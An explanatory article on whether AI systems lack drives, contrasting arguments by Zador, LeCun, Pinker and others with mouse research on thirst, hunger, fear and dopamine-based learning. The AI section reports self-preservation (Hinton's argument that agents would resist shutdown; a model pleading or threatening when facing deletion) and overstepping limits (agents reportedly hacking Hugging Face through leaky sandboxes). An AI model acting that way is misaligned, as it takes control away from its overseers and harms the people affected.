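# Innate drive circuits in the brain, and whether trained AI systems lack or acquire drives

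## What is the argument that AI will have no drives?

A drive is an internal state, such as hunger or thirst, that pushes an animal to seek or avoid something and eases when the need is met. Animals have drives because they evolved. Because artificial intelligence (AI) systems did not evolve, some neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists have concluded that they will have no drives unless somebody builds them in.

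Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun put forward this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short, much-cited essay they wrote for *Scientific American*'s blog network in September 2019. Zador is a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who argued in a 2019 paper that the genome encodes most animal behaviour. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was then chief AI scientist at Facebook and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs.

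### The 2019 essay

Zador and LeCun's essay responds to a plot familiar from films. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* the ship's computer, HAL, turns on the crew to preserve itself, and in *The Terminator* a defence network becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Both stories assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine will do whatever it must to survive, which will probably include ruling over people. The essay's argument against this assumption has four premises and two conclusions.

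1. Natural selection gave animals their goals. Survival and reproduction are instincts that lie deep in the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms.
2. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means and leaves the goal open.
3. The impulse to dominate others comes from the survival instinct. Intelligence alone does not produce it.
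4. AI systems did not pass through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.
5. In AI, therefore, intelligence and survival come apart, and intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.
6. An accidental takeover by AI is therefore unlikely.

The link between survival and dominance in premise 3 is plainest in the essay's subtitle. The text focuses more on the other half of the premise, that intelligence does not make an animal want power. Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, claws and flight, which also help animals survive, and nobody thinks horns create a wish to rule. They suggest that people wrongly think intelligence creates such a wish because their ancestors were often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals win rank, and rank helped them reproduce.

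Zador and LeCun speculate that the link between intelligence and the drive to dominate might look less inevitable if humans had descended from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while males live in looser groups and fight often, since only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are largely solitary. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over access to females. The essay's implicit argument is that the two sexes of a species are about equally intelligent but differ greatly in how much they fight for rank, so something other than intelligence must account for the difference. Zador and LeCun propose that testosterone correlates better with the drive to dominate. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

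These examples all concern dominance rather than survival, which male and female elephants presumably care about equally. The essay's claim that AI will have no survival instinct relies only on the evolutionary premises.

The conclusion is also narrower than the title suggests. Zador and LeCun reject the idea of a takeover that nobody intended, but they expect people to turn AI into weapons, and they take seriously an estimate that it could displace 47 percent of American jobs. They can even imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war. In their worst case, humans still command the robots and are to blame.

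### Similar arguments from psychology

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, had made much the same case before them. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he defined intelligence as the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal, and called the goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself". He attributed megalomaniac despots to testosterone-sensitive circuits that natural selection shaped in humans. He found it telling that people who predict AI disaster seldom imagine a machine that develops "along female lines", able to solve problems but uninterested in domination.

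Pinker repeated the argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, from which Popular Science adapted *We’re told to fear robots*. He compares the fear of a robot uprising to the fear that jet planes, having outflown eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He writes that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because a competitive process produced it. He argues that a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker has a second argument, which Zador and LeCun do not use. He considers balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means by a request to be part of intelligence, so he concludes that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would not wreck the world by taking an order too literally.

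John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, makes a more limited claim that applies only to AI as it stood in 2015. In most of *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), he argues that any program that makes a mind clever about one thing makes it stupid about others, so there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to be found. He turns to motives only at the end. Animals, he writes, are "motivated intelligences capable of taking action". The AI systems of the time were at most trivially motivated, their motives had no connection to a comprehensive picture of the world, and they could take only a narrow range of actions, such as running a refinery. Tooby agrees that people project "primate dominance dramas" onto machines, but he says outright that engineers could turn these passive systems into ones "seething with desire", which he thought would be insane.

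Philosophers now treat the 2019 essay as a standard position. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper by the philosopher Maarten Boudry and a colleague, cites it as the optimists' reply to anyone who expects AI to share human vices. Boudry's own version of the argument puts a condition on premise 4. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, he accepts that machines competing to reproduce without human supervision would come to resist being switched off. But he thinks present-day AI development is more like the breeding of domestic animals, because people choose the friendly and obedient systems to "reproduce".

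Neither LeCun nor Pinker has changed his view much since. At a conference in India in February 2026, LeCun said that humans desire domination because we are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines would share this desire only "if we hardwire it into them" (ThePrint, *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*, 2026). Pinker wrote in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), addressed to a blogger who thinks AI may well cause human extinction, that he still finds most such scenarios preposterous.

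### Where drives sit in the brain

Zador and LeCun do not name any part of the brain, and Pinker says only that the circuit for dominance is in the "limbic brain", an old and loose term for a group of structures around the top of the brainstem. Fuller versions of the argument, such as the one by Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and neuroscience writer, depend on the brain's anatomy, but a rough knowledge of it is enough to follow them.

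The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, a few millimetres thick in humans. It learns models of the world and supports planning and language. Anything beneath it is subcortical. Two subcortical regions matter most for drives. The hypothalamus, an almond-sized region at the base of the brain, helps regulate hunger, thirst, body temperature and sexual behaviour. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, keeps the heart and lungs working and contains circuits for simple, fast behaviour such as swallowing and startling.

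Neuroscientists call a circuit innate if it develops from the genome's instructions without the animal having to learn it from experience. The argument is that drives come mostly from innate circuits below the cortex, that intelligence comes mostly from the cortex, and that AI developers are building something like the cortex without those circuits.

### Goals, rewards and how a language model learns

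Goals are a broader category than drives. A chess program has the goal of checkmate, in the sense that it picks moves that make checkmate more likely, but it has no internal state that builds up between games and eases when it wins. Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with another goal. For example, a person might look for car keys to get to work.

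The word "drive" covers two things in this debate. Hunger fits the definition well because it rises, directs behaviour and subsides after a meal. The "drive for domination" in the 2019 essay fits less well, since ambitious people do not reliably stop seeking power after a promotion. A better name for this second kind is "drive-like disposition", meaning a stable tendency to seek or avoid something across many situations, whatever produced it.

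A reward function, by contrast, is the rule that scores outcomes and so determines what a learning system is trained to achieve. In a program that learns to play a video game, the score might be the points on the screen. Training uses these scores to change the system, but the system does not necessarily end up with the score as its goal.

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two main stages. Each model is a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the model is trained on an enormous amount of mostly human-written text. At each position, the training algorithm computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is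 about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the penalty. After trillions of these steps, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including an argument between lovers or the last words of a dying computer.

After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Developers usually train it on examples of good answers first and then use reinforcement learning. The model produces several attempts at a task, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For conversation, the score often comes from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. For programming, it can come from checking whether the code passes its tests.

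The 2019 essay's phrase "the goals we set" can therefore mean either the instruction a user types into a language model or the reward function a developer chose months earlier. Developers write the reward function but not the model's weights.

### Three claims that people run together

The argument that AI will have no drives contains three separate claims. The first is that AI lacks animal drives, meaning that nothing in it corresponds to hunger, fear or the craving for rank. The second is that AI lacks goals. The third, which is only about behavior, is that AI will not act as if it wanted to survive, for example by resisting shutdown or copying itself to another computer.

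Writers often shift from one of these to another. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) denies in a single sentence that today's systems have developed goals of their own, desires or the will to survive. In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015), the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel starts from the idea that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, then immediately observes that computers do not mind being switched off.

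One of these claims can be true of a system when another is false. The chess program has a goal but no animal drives, and, as Boudry points out, no chess engine resists being unplugged when it is one move from mate. If a user sets up a story about a computer facing deletion, a language model with no lasting goals might still produce the pleading or threats that such stories usually contain. Whether that is only role-play matters a good deal for how we describe the model's inner workings, but it matters less for safety once the model can act. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who is sceptical of machine survival instincts, told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to a person's bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

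Zador and LeCun assert that AI lacks animal drives, but the fifth step of their argument requires it to have goals. LeCun wants machines to be more goal-directed than they are now. In a talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called for systems that plan their actions "so as to fulfill an objective" and that are controllable by design. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun blamed the leaky "sandboxes", the sealed-off environments that should have contained the agents, and said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. On this account, an AI can cause harm by pursuing a goal without having any drive of its own.

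Most of the disagreement is about whether a machine with goals but no survival instinct would still act to keep itself running. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thinks it would. He told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve what people asked of it, even if nobody gave it survival as a goal. This is a case of what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same subgoals useful.

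Mitchell replies that people do not pursue goals this way, since someone sent to fetch a cup of coffee does not start by amassing resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. Boudry argues that engineers can give a machine goals that apply only while it is running and always yield to new instructions, and that such goals give it no reason to keep itself switched on. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo makes the more fundamental objection that survival cannot be a subgoal at all. He argues that a system cares about anything only if it has something like a body that will fall apart unless the system keeps working to maintain it.

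## How do circuits below the cortex generate drives?

Neuroscientists have learned most of what they know about individual drives from mice, because in mice they can turn one type of brain cell on or off and watch what the animal does next. Their main tool is optogenetics. Researchers use a virus to carry the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the brain, arrange for only the chosen cells to make the protein, and implant an optical fibre above them. Light makes the cells fire if the protein is channelrhodopsin, while certain other proteins make light silence them. Switching cells on tests whether their activity is enough to produce a behaviour, and silencing them tests whether the behaviour depends on them. Researchers can also make cells glow when they are active, which lets them record a drive as it rises and falls in a freely moving mouse.

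### Thirst

Thirst is the easiest drive to follow from start to finish. It begins in the subfornical organ, a tiny structure deep in the brain with close connections to the hypothalamus. In most of the brain, a barrier in the blood vessel walls stops many substances in the blood from reaching neurons. The subfornical organ lacks this barrier, so its cells can respond to the blood directly.

In *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016) injected mice with various substances and recorded the activity of their thirst neurons. Strong salt solution made the neurons more active. So did an equally concentrated solution of mannitol, which contains no salt, so the neurons must respond to how concentrated the blood is. They also became more active when blood volume or blood pressure fell, but not when the researchers blocked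 the hormone angiotensin.

In *Thirst driving and suppressing signals encoded by distinct neural populations*, Oka, Ye and Zuker (2015) let mice drink their fill, then used light to switch on the excitatory cells of the subfornical organ. In more than 90 percent of trials, the mice looked for water and drank. They began after 10 to 20 seconds on average, according to The Jackson Laboratory, a supplier of laboratory mice, and stopped within a few seconds of the light going off. In a 15-minute test in which the light went on and off every 30 seconds, mice that had not been thirsty drank nearly 8 percent of their body weight, about as much as mice that had gone two days without water. For a 70-kilogram person, that would be more than five litres.

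Activating the cells with light made the mice want water, not just lick and swallow. They ignored honey, glycerol and mineral oil, and they still refused water that was bitter or very salty, so the usual safeguards against poison remained in place. Oka and colleagues also found a second group of cells in the subfornical organ with the opposite effect. Switching these on cut licking by more than 80 percent in thirsty mice, but it didn't stop hungry mice from taking sugar or salt-starved mice from taking salt.

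Drinking depends on the excitatory cells too. Zimmerman and colleagues kept mice from water overnight and then silenced the cells with light. The dehydrated mice did not drink the water in front of them until the light went off, and about two minutes later they began drinking avidly. Together, the two experiments show that a mouse's drinking follows the activity of these cells even when that activity does not match its body's need for water.

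Thirst cells normally become less active long before the body has rehydrated. Water takes 15 to 30 minutes to start entering the blood, as Augustine notes in a doctoral thesis on thirst, but animals stop drinking much sooner. Zimmerman and colleagues found that the cells' activity began to drop at the first lick and was well down within a minute. The mice drank until this activity returned to its normal level. Blood samples taken five minutes after the mice got water showed no change in concentration.

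Seeing water did not change the cells' activity, and neither did hundreds of licks at an empty bottle, so the signal seems to come from liquid in the mouth. Cold metal on the tongue also reduced their activity, which may be why sucking ice relieves thirst in people. When mice drank very salty water, the activity fell at first, as it does with fresh water, but rose again after about a minute, probably because a slower signal from the gut, which measures the water and salt that have arrived, had corrected the first one.

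Part of the signal that turns off thirst travels through a neighbouring region, the median preoptic nucleus, where Augustine, Gokce and colleagues identified a separate set of inhibitory cells. Drinking activates these cells, which then suppress the thirst cells. When researchers disable the inhibitory cells, mice drink too much.

*A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* (Liu, Namkung and colleagues, 2026) found that the quick relief from drinking is learned rather than wired in by evolution. The experiments used sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but absorbs none of the water. At first, sham drinking reduced the activity of the thirst cells for tens of minutes, and the more the animal drank, the further the activity fell. With repeated sham drinking, the effect faded. The animals had evidently learned from a lifetime of drinking that water in the mouth is followed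 by water in the blood half an hour later, and they unlearned this when it stopped being true.

### Hunger

The best-studied hunger cells are the AgRP neurons, named after a molecule they release, agouti-related peptide. They sit in the arcuate nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. Their main inputs are hormones. The review *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* describes how leptin, which fat cells secrete, makes AgRP neurons less active. Another hormone, ghrelin, makes them more active. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) injected ghrelin into mice. The neurons' activity began to rise after about half a minute and was up by 71 percent after five minutes. When an animal goes without food, the activity builds over many hours.

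In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), researchers used light to activate as few as 800 AgRP neurons in mice, which began eating voraciously within minutes. The mice ate more when the light reached more cells, flashed faster or stayed on longer. They chose food over water without any training or earlier exposure to the light. Stimulating the neighbouring POMC neurons, which oppose the AgRP neurons, made mice eat less and lose weight.

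Optogenetic experiments can exaggerate a circuit's effects because they make cells fire faster than they naturally do. Most studies of AgRP neurons use 20 flashes of light a second. In the published reviews of a later paper, *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, a referee pointed out that these neurons naturally fire about 1.4 times a second in the morning and 7.6 times a second later in the day. The paper's main effect still held at 10 flashes a second, which is closer to the natural range.

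Adult mice that lose their AgRP neurons starve to death within a few days, according to *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking*. But the review *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that destroying the same neurons in newborn mice hardly affects how they eat. Some of the neurons' connections do not form until a week after birth, so the young brain presumably has time to build appetite in another way.

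AgRP neurons may also matter for weight-loss medicine. Incretin drugs, which include the newer weight-loss injections, quiet these neurons in mice. In *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake*, researchers used light to switch the neurons back on, which restored only part of the lost appetite.

### Why hunger cells fall silent before the first bite

When Chen and colleagues put a pellet of chow in the cage of a mouse that had fasted overnight, activity in its AgRP neurons began to fall at once and was down by 37 percent after five minutes. Video showed that 96 percent of the drop came before the first bite, although the researchers had expected activity to fall gradually as the mouse ate. A rubber stopper about the size of a pellet had almost no effect. Peanut butter had a larger effect than chow, and it reduced activity even when the mice could see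 and smell it but not eat it. The drop was reversible, so seeing food did not end hunger permanently.

This is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of a drive as a thermostat, in which a shortage turns the cells on and correcting it turns them off. It also leaves unclear how hunger cells make a mouse eat if they are quiet while it is eating.

Zachary Knight, whose laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) made these recordings, first concluded that the cells are mainly for finding food. He told UCSF (2015) that drugs that act on them might affect the decision to go to the grocery store, but not necessarily the decision to take another bite. People can eat dessert after dinner without being hungry, because it tastes good.

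Later work in the same laboratory found that the effect of AgRP neurons on eating outlasts their activity. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers stimulated these neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food in the cage, then stopped the stimulation and brought in food. Every mouse ate on its first trial, and the mice ate nearly as much as they would have after an overnight fast. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, a follow-up study, traced this lasting effect to neuropeptide Y, another messenger that the neurons release.

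Unlike hunger, thirst does not carry over after the stimulation ends. When Oka and colleagues stimulated the thirst cells without water in the cage, then offered water seconds after turning off the light, the mice showed no extra interest in it. Hunger cells also quieten earlier, at the sight of food, while the sight of water has no effect on thirst cells. Otherwise, the signals that turn the two drives off work similarly. Knight told Scientific American that in both systems a fast signal from the mouth or throat provides an estimate of what the animal has taken in, and a slower one from the gut confirms it a few minutes later.

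Early relief makes sense because digestion is slow, and an animal that kept drinking until its blood had recovered would drink far too much. Zimmerman and colleagues found that eating, by contrast, raises the activity of thirst cells before the food affects the blood, and that mice with silenced thirst cells drink much less with their food. So the activity of these cells reflects both what the body lacks and what is probably about to happen to it.

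Researchers still disagree about how the activity of these cells leads an animal to act. Drive reduction theory, which psychologists have debated for about seventy years, holds that a drive is an unpleasant state and that animals act to end it. Thirst seems to fit this theory. Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* describes a Stanford study that supported it, and *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* concludes that mice drink because drinking makes something unpleasant stop.

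Hunger may drive eating both by being unpleasant and by making food more rewarding. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) found that mice avoid having their AgRP neurons switched on, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant. But this activity falls as soon as a mouse sees food, so the desire to end it would not fully explain why the mouse then eats. The prestimulation experiment suggests that hunger also makes food more rewarding once the mouse has found it. The unpleasantness could therefore drive the mouse to search for food, while the reward leads it to eat what it finds.

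### Flight from a looming shadow

Fear of an approaching predator has to work much faster than hunger. Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, put mice one at a time in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a nest in the corner. After ten quiet minutes, a dark disc appeared overhead and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the mouse's visual field in a quarter of a second. Twenty degrees is about the width of a spread hand at arm's length. The disc grew this way 15 times, with short pauses between.

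Most of the ten mice ran for the nest, and the rest froze. Three began running less than 250 milliseconds after the disc appeared, before it had finished growing. The response was very selective. No mouse fled within a second when shown a white disc on grey, a dark disc that dimmed without growing, or a bright disc that shrank. A dark disc shown through the floor had no effect. A disc growing ten times more slowly was also ineffective, and one growing ten times faster produced later escapes.

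The signal runs from the retina to the superior colliculus, a structure in the roof of the midbrain, which is the upper part of the brainstem. The review *The neural circuits of innate fear* reports that overhead shadows activate this structure, that stimulating it electrically or chemically makes animals behave defensively, and that damage to it weakens their reaction to an approaching threat. Asterisk magazine describes the superior colliculus as a separate and mostly innate visual system, quick enough for an animal to react before its cortex has finished processing the scene.

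From there the response divides. In *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, researchers showed a growing disc to 58 male mice that had never seen one. Some ran and then froze, while others froze immediately. The researchers attributed the two patterns to different midbrain circuits. *Different coding characteristics between flight and freezing in dorsal periaqueductal gray*, a study of another midbrain region involved in defence, found that a growing disc mostly makes mice run, while a shadow sweeping across the ceiling mostly makes them freeze. A hawk passing overhead may not have seen the mouse, and moving would give the mouse away.

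Escape normally ends when the mouse reaches shelter. The response can also wear off with repetition, because neurons in the deeper layers of the superior colliculus respond less to a shadow that keeps appearing in the same place.

Yilmaz and Meister call the mouse's defensive reaction an essential reflex and compare it to the narrowing of the pupil in bright light. Unlike hunger, the urge to escape does not build up while a mouse goes without seeing a hawk. But the mouse's condition does affect how it reacts. The laboratory moved from Harvard to Caltech partway through the study, and the Harvard mice, unlike the Caltech mice, had always fled and never frozen. Yilmaz and Meister suspected that different housing had left the two groups in different internal states.

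### Loneliness and other social drives

Recent work has found circuits for wanting company that are of the same general kind as those for hunger, thirst and fear, which concern the body's safety. Asterisk's essay cites a paper from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, which describes company as something an animal needs in a certain amount, like water. In the laboratory's account, isolation produces an unpleasant state that the researchers compare to loneliness. This state makes a mouse seek out other mice and interact with them more than usual, much as a fasted mouse overeats. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech described a different set of hypothalamic neurons, which combine an animal's level of sexual drive with physical contact to determine whether it mates.

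The review *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) lists these results among others. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itch, nausea, the urge to breathe and something like the experience of isolation. The review also includes dominance, puberty and body fat among the things that change how strong an animal's drives are, so an animal's rank can affect its drives even if it has no drive to gain rank.

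### What people feel when doctors stimulate these regions

A mouse will work to get water, but it can't describe being thirsty as a person can. A few people have had electrodes in the same parts of the brain. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* cites case studies in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame, extreme generosity or déjà vu.

These cases suggest that activity below the cortex can set off feelings much more complicated than hunger. But they are much weaker evidence than the mouse experiments about where such feelings come from, because each describes very few people and an electrode stimulates whatever is near its tip. In the subfornical organ, for example, cells that cause thirst lie beside cells that suppress it, so current there would affect both. The hypothalamus also has connections to the cortex, so someone who suddenly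 feels ashamed during stimulation may be drawing on what they have learned about other people.

### Which parts are innate?

The usual test of innateness is whether an animal responds correctly the first time. Mice fled the dark disc on their first exposure. Stimulating AgRP neurons made mice eat without training, and every mouse's hunger cells responded to food on the first trial.

For hunger and thirst, this test is limited because the mice were adults that had eaten and drunk all their lives. The experiments show that a mouse does not have to learn what to do when a laser switches on its hunger cells, but it may already have learned a lot about what food looks like and where the water bottle is. Chen and colleagues got a more revealing result with chocolate, which their mice had never encountered. The AgRP neurons became less active on the first trial, so some features of food seem to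 quiet them without experience of that food. By the fourth trial, the response was more than twice as fast.

The looming shadow is a stronger test, since a laboratory mouse has never had a hawk dive at it. Even so, the response is not there from the start. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* reports that 11 of 12 mice did not run at 16 days old, a few days after their eyes open. A third of the mice this age froze, which suggests that they noticed the threat, but they moved slowly in general and may not have been able to run properly yet. An innate circuit can take weeks to mature, and ordinary visual experience might help it develop without teaching the animal anything about hawks.

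The best-supported conclusion is that mice inherit both the cells that respond to the blood, the hormones or the shadow and the link from those cells to a broad kind of action. The details are partly learned. The clearest example is Liu and colleagues' sham-drinking experiment, which showed that experience shapes even the signal that a mouse has drunk enough.

### Four features of a biological drive

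Hunger and thirst have four features in common, which together give a more exact idea of what a drive is.

1. **An internal variable.** Something in the body changes over time and matters to the animal, such as the concentration of its blood or the size of its energy stores.
2. **A trigger.** Dedicated cells become active when the variable moves too far in one direction, or when something suggests that it soon will, as eating does for thirst.
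3. **A push to act.** The activity makes the animal seek one kind of thing, and leaves it free to find that thing in whatever way works. It can do this by being unpleasant, by making the goal more rewarding, or both.
4. **An off-signal.** The activity falls when the animal gets what it needs or is about to, usually well before the body has recovered.

Loneliness appears to fit the same pattern as thirst, with time spent alone taking the place of a water shortage. Flight from a shadow fits less well. It has a trigger, a push to act and an end, but the trigger is outside the body, and the internal state that Yilmaz and Meister suspected seems only to change the form of the response. This flight is closer to a reflex, though one that can set off a whole escape plan.

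In these experiments, the "survival instinct" of Zador and LeCun's essay is a collection of separate circuits. Each responds to one narrow variable that affected whether the animal's ancestors lived, and none of these variables is survival itself. Researchers can disable one circuit and leave the others working. When Zimmerman and colleagues silenced the thirst cells of hungry mice, the mice ate a normal amount but drank very little.

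## How do innate drives attach to things an animal has to learn about?

A mouse inherits the cells that make it want water, but it has to learn that the water comes from a metal spout. In people, drives also attach to things even further removed from what the genome specifies, such as a job offer or a bank balance. The usual explanation is that inherited circuits signal when something good or bad has happened, and the rest of the brain learns to predict those signals and seek whatever leads to the good ones.

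### Dopamine and the reward prediction error

The best-known of these signals comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. These cells release dopamine in the frontal cortex and in the striatum, a large structure below the cortex that helps select actions. Early evidence linked them to reward. Cocaine and amphetamine work partly by prolonging dopamine's effects, and rats will press a bar to electrically stimulate pathways linked to the dopamine neurons, often choosing this over food or sex.

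Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, gave a more exact account of what the cells do, based on recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and a drop of fruit juice followed. The neurons' response changed as the monkey learned:

- At the start of training, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived.
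- After several days, they fired when the light came on, and the juice itself had no effect.
- If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its resting rate at exactly the time when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

The firing therefore tracks the difference between the reward the monkey gets and the reward it expected, which is known as the reward prediction error. Schultz and colleagues took the formula for it from temporal difference learning, a method that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate, *V*, of all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. At each moment it computes an error:

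δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*V*(*t*+1) − *V*(*t*)

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at this moment, *V*(*t*) is the reward the learner expected from this moment on, *V*(*t*+1) is what it expects one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts. The learner raises its estimate for the cues that came before if the error is positive and lowers it if the error is negative.

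Suppose the juice is worth 1 and, for simplicity, γ is also 1. An untrained monkey expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which matches the burst in the recordings. In a trained monkey, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, which is also a burst. The error at the juice is then 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which matches the lack of response. If the juice fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which matches the dip.

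The same rule explains why, in experiments, a rat that has learned that a light means food learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. The rat already expects food when it sees the light, so when the food arrives there is no error to learn from.

For drives, the most important finding is that the burst moved from the juice to the light. The light meant nothing to the monkey at first, but after training it made the monkey reach for the lever. A cue like this can then act as a reward itself, so the animal learns about whatever comes before the cue. Value can spread backwards in this way to things that look nothing like food.

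Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons fired in much the same way for a small piece of apple as for a drop of juice. A burst of firing can signal that something was better than expected, but apparently not what it was.

### Where the reward comes from

Temporal difference learning takes the reward *r* as given. The designer of a computer program chooses *r*, but in an animal something has to determine that juice is worth 1 and a puff of air is not.

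Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that drives determine it. They describe the body by a list of variables, such as temperature and blood glucose, each with a set point where it ought to be. The drive, *D*, is the body's distance from its set points, and the reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance:

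*D* = (Σ |*h*\* − *h*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

In these formulas *h* is the current level of a variable, *h*\* is its set point, and *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive grows.

A simple example has one variable, with drive equal to the square of its distance from the set point (*n* = 2, *m* = 1). Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and an animal is at 60. Its drive is 40² = 1,600. A meal worth 20 units takes it to 80, where its drive is 20² = 400, so the reward is the difference, 1,200. If the animal starts at 90, the same meal takes it to 110, which is equally far from the set point, so the reward is zero. If it starts at 100, the reward is −400, and the animal would learn to avoid the meal.

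The published model uses values of *m* above 1, which makes needs interact, so a very thirsty animal finds food less rewarding. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) report that experimenters have seen this kind of competition between needs in real behaviour. They trace the idea to the psychologist Clark Hull's version of drive reduction theory.

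Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes this reward will also keep its body as close as possible to the set points over time. The proof works only if later rewards count for less. Otherwise, the penalty for leaving a set point and the reward for returning to it would cancel out, so an animal could starve itself nearly to death and then eat its way back without reducing its total reward.

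An animal that learns in this way can also act before a need arises. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated animal that learned from drive reduction acquired the same habit.

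Food and water take a long time to change the state of the body, and an animal would struggle to learn what caused a reward that arrived half an hour after a meal. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the benefit from taste and similar cues in the mouth. This fits the early signals that quiet thirst cells, and it could explain overeating, since the brain may overestimate the benefit of very tasty food.

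### The salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a case where a cue that had always led to something nasty stopped being repellent before the animal had any better experiences with it. If animals learned only from prediction errors, the cue would have stayed repellent until they had such experiences.

Researchers fitted 12 rats with a tube for squirting liquid into the mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, followed by a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 squirts, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

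Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the effects of a severe lack of salt, which the rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water after it. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it, although the salt water had disgusted them when they last tasted it. Their interest in the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not just made them more interested in levers in general. When the rats received the salt water later that day, they showed 40 times as many signs of enjoyment, such as licking, as on any earlier day. Once their salt levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction.

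A single stored value for the lever can't explain this, because that value would have been strongly negative. The rats must have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, and their brains must have re-evaluated that taste based on what the body now lacked. Robinson and Berridge represent this with a factor, κ, for the current state of the brain. The lever's reward value becomes *r* + log κ, where *r* is the value learned in the past. In a rat with normal salt levels, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the lever stays repellent. In a salt-deprived rat, κ is large enough to make the total positive.

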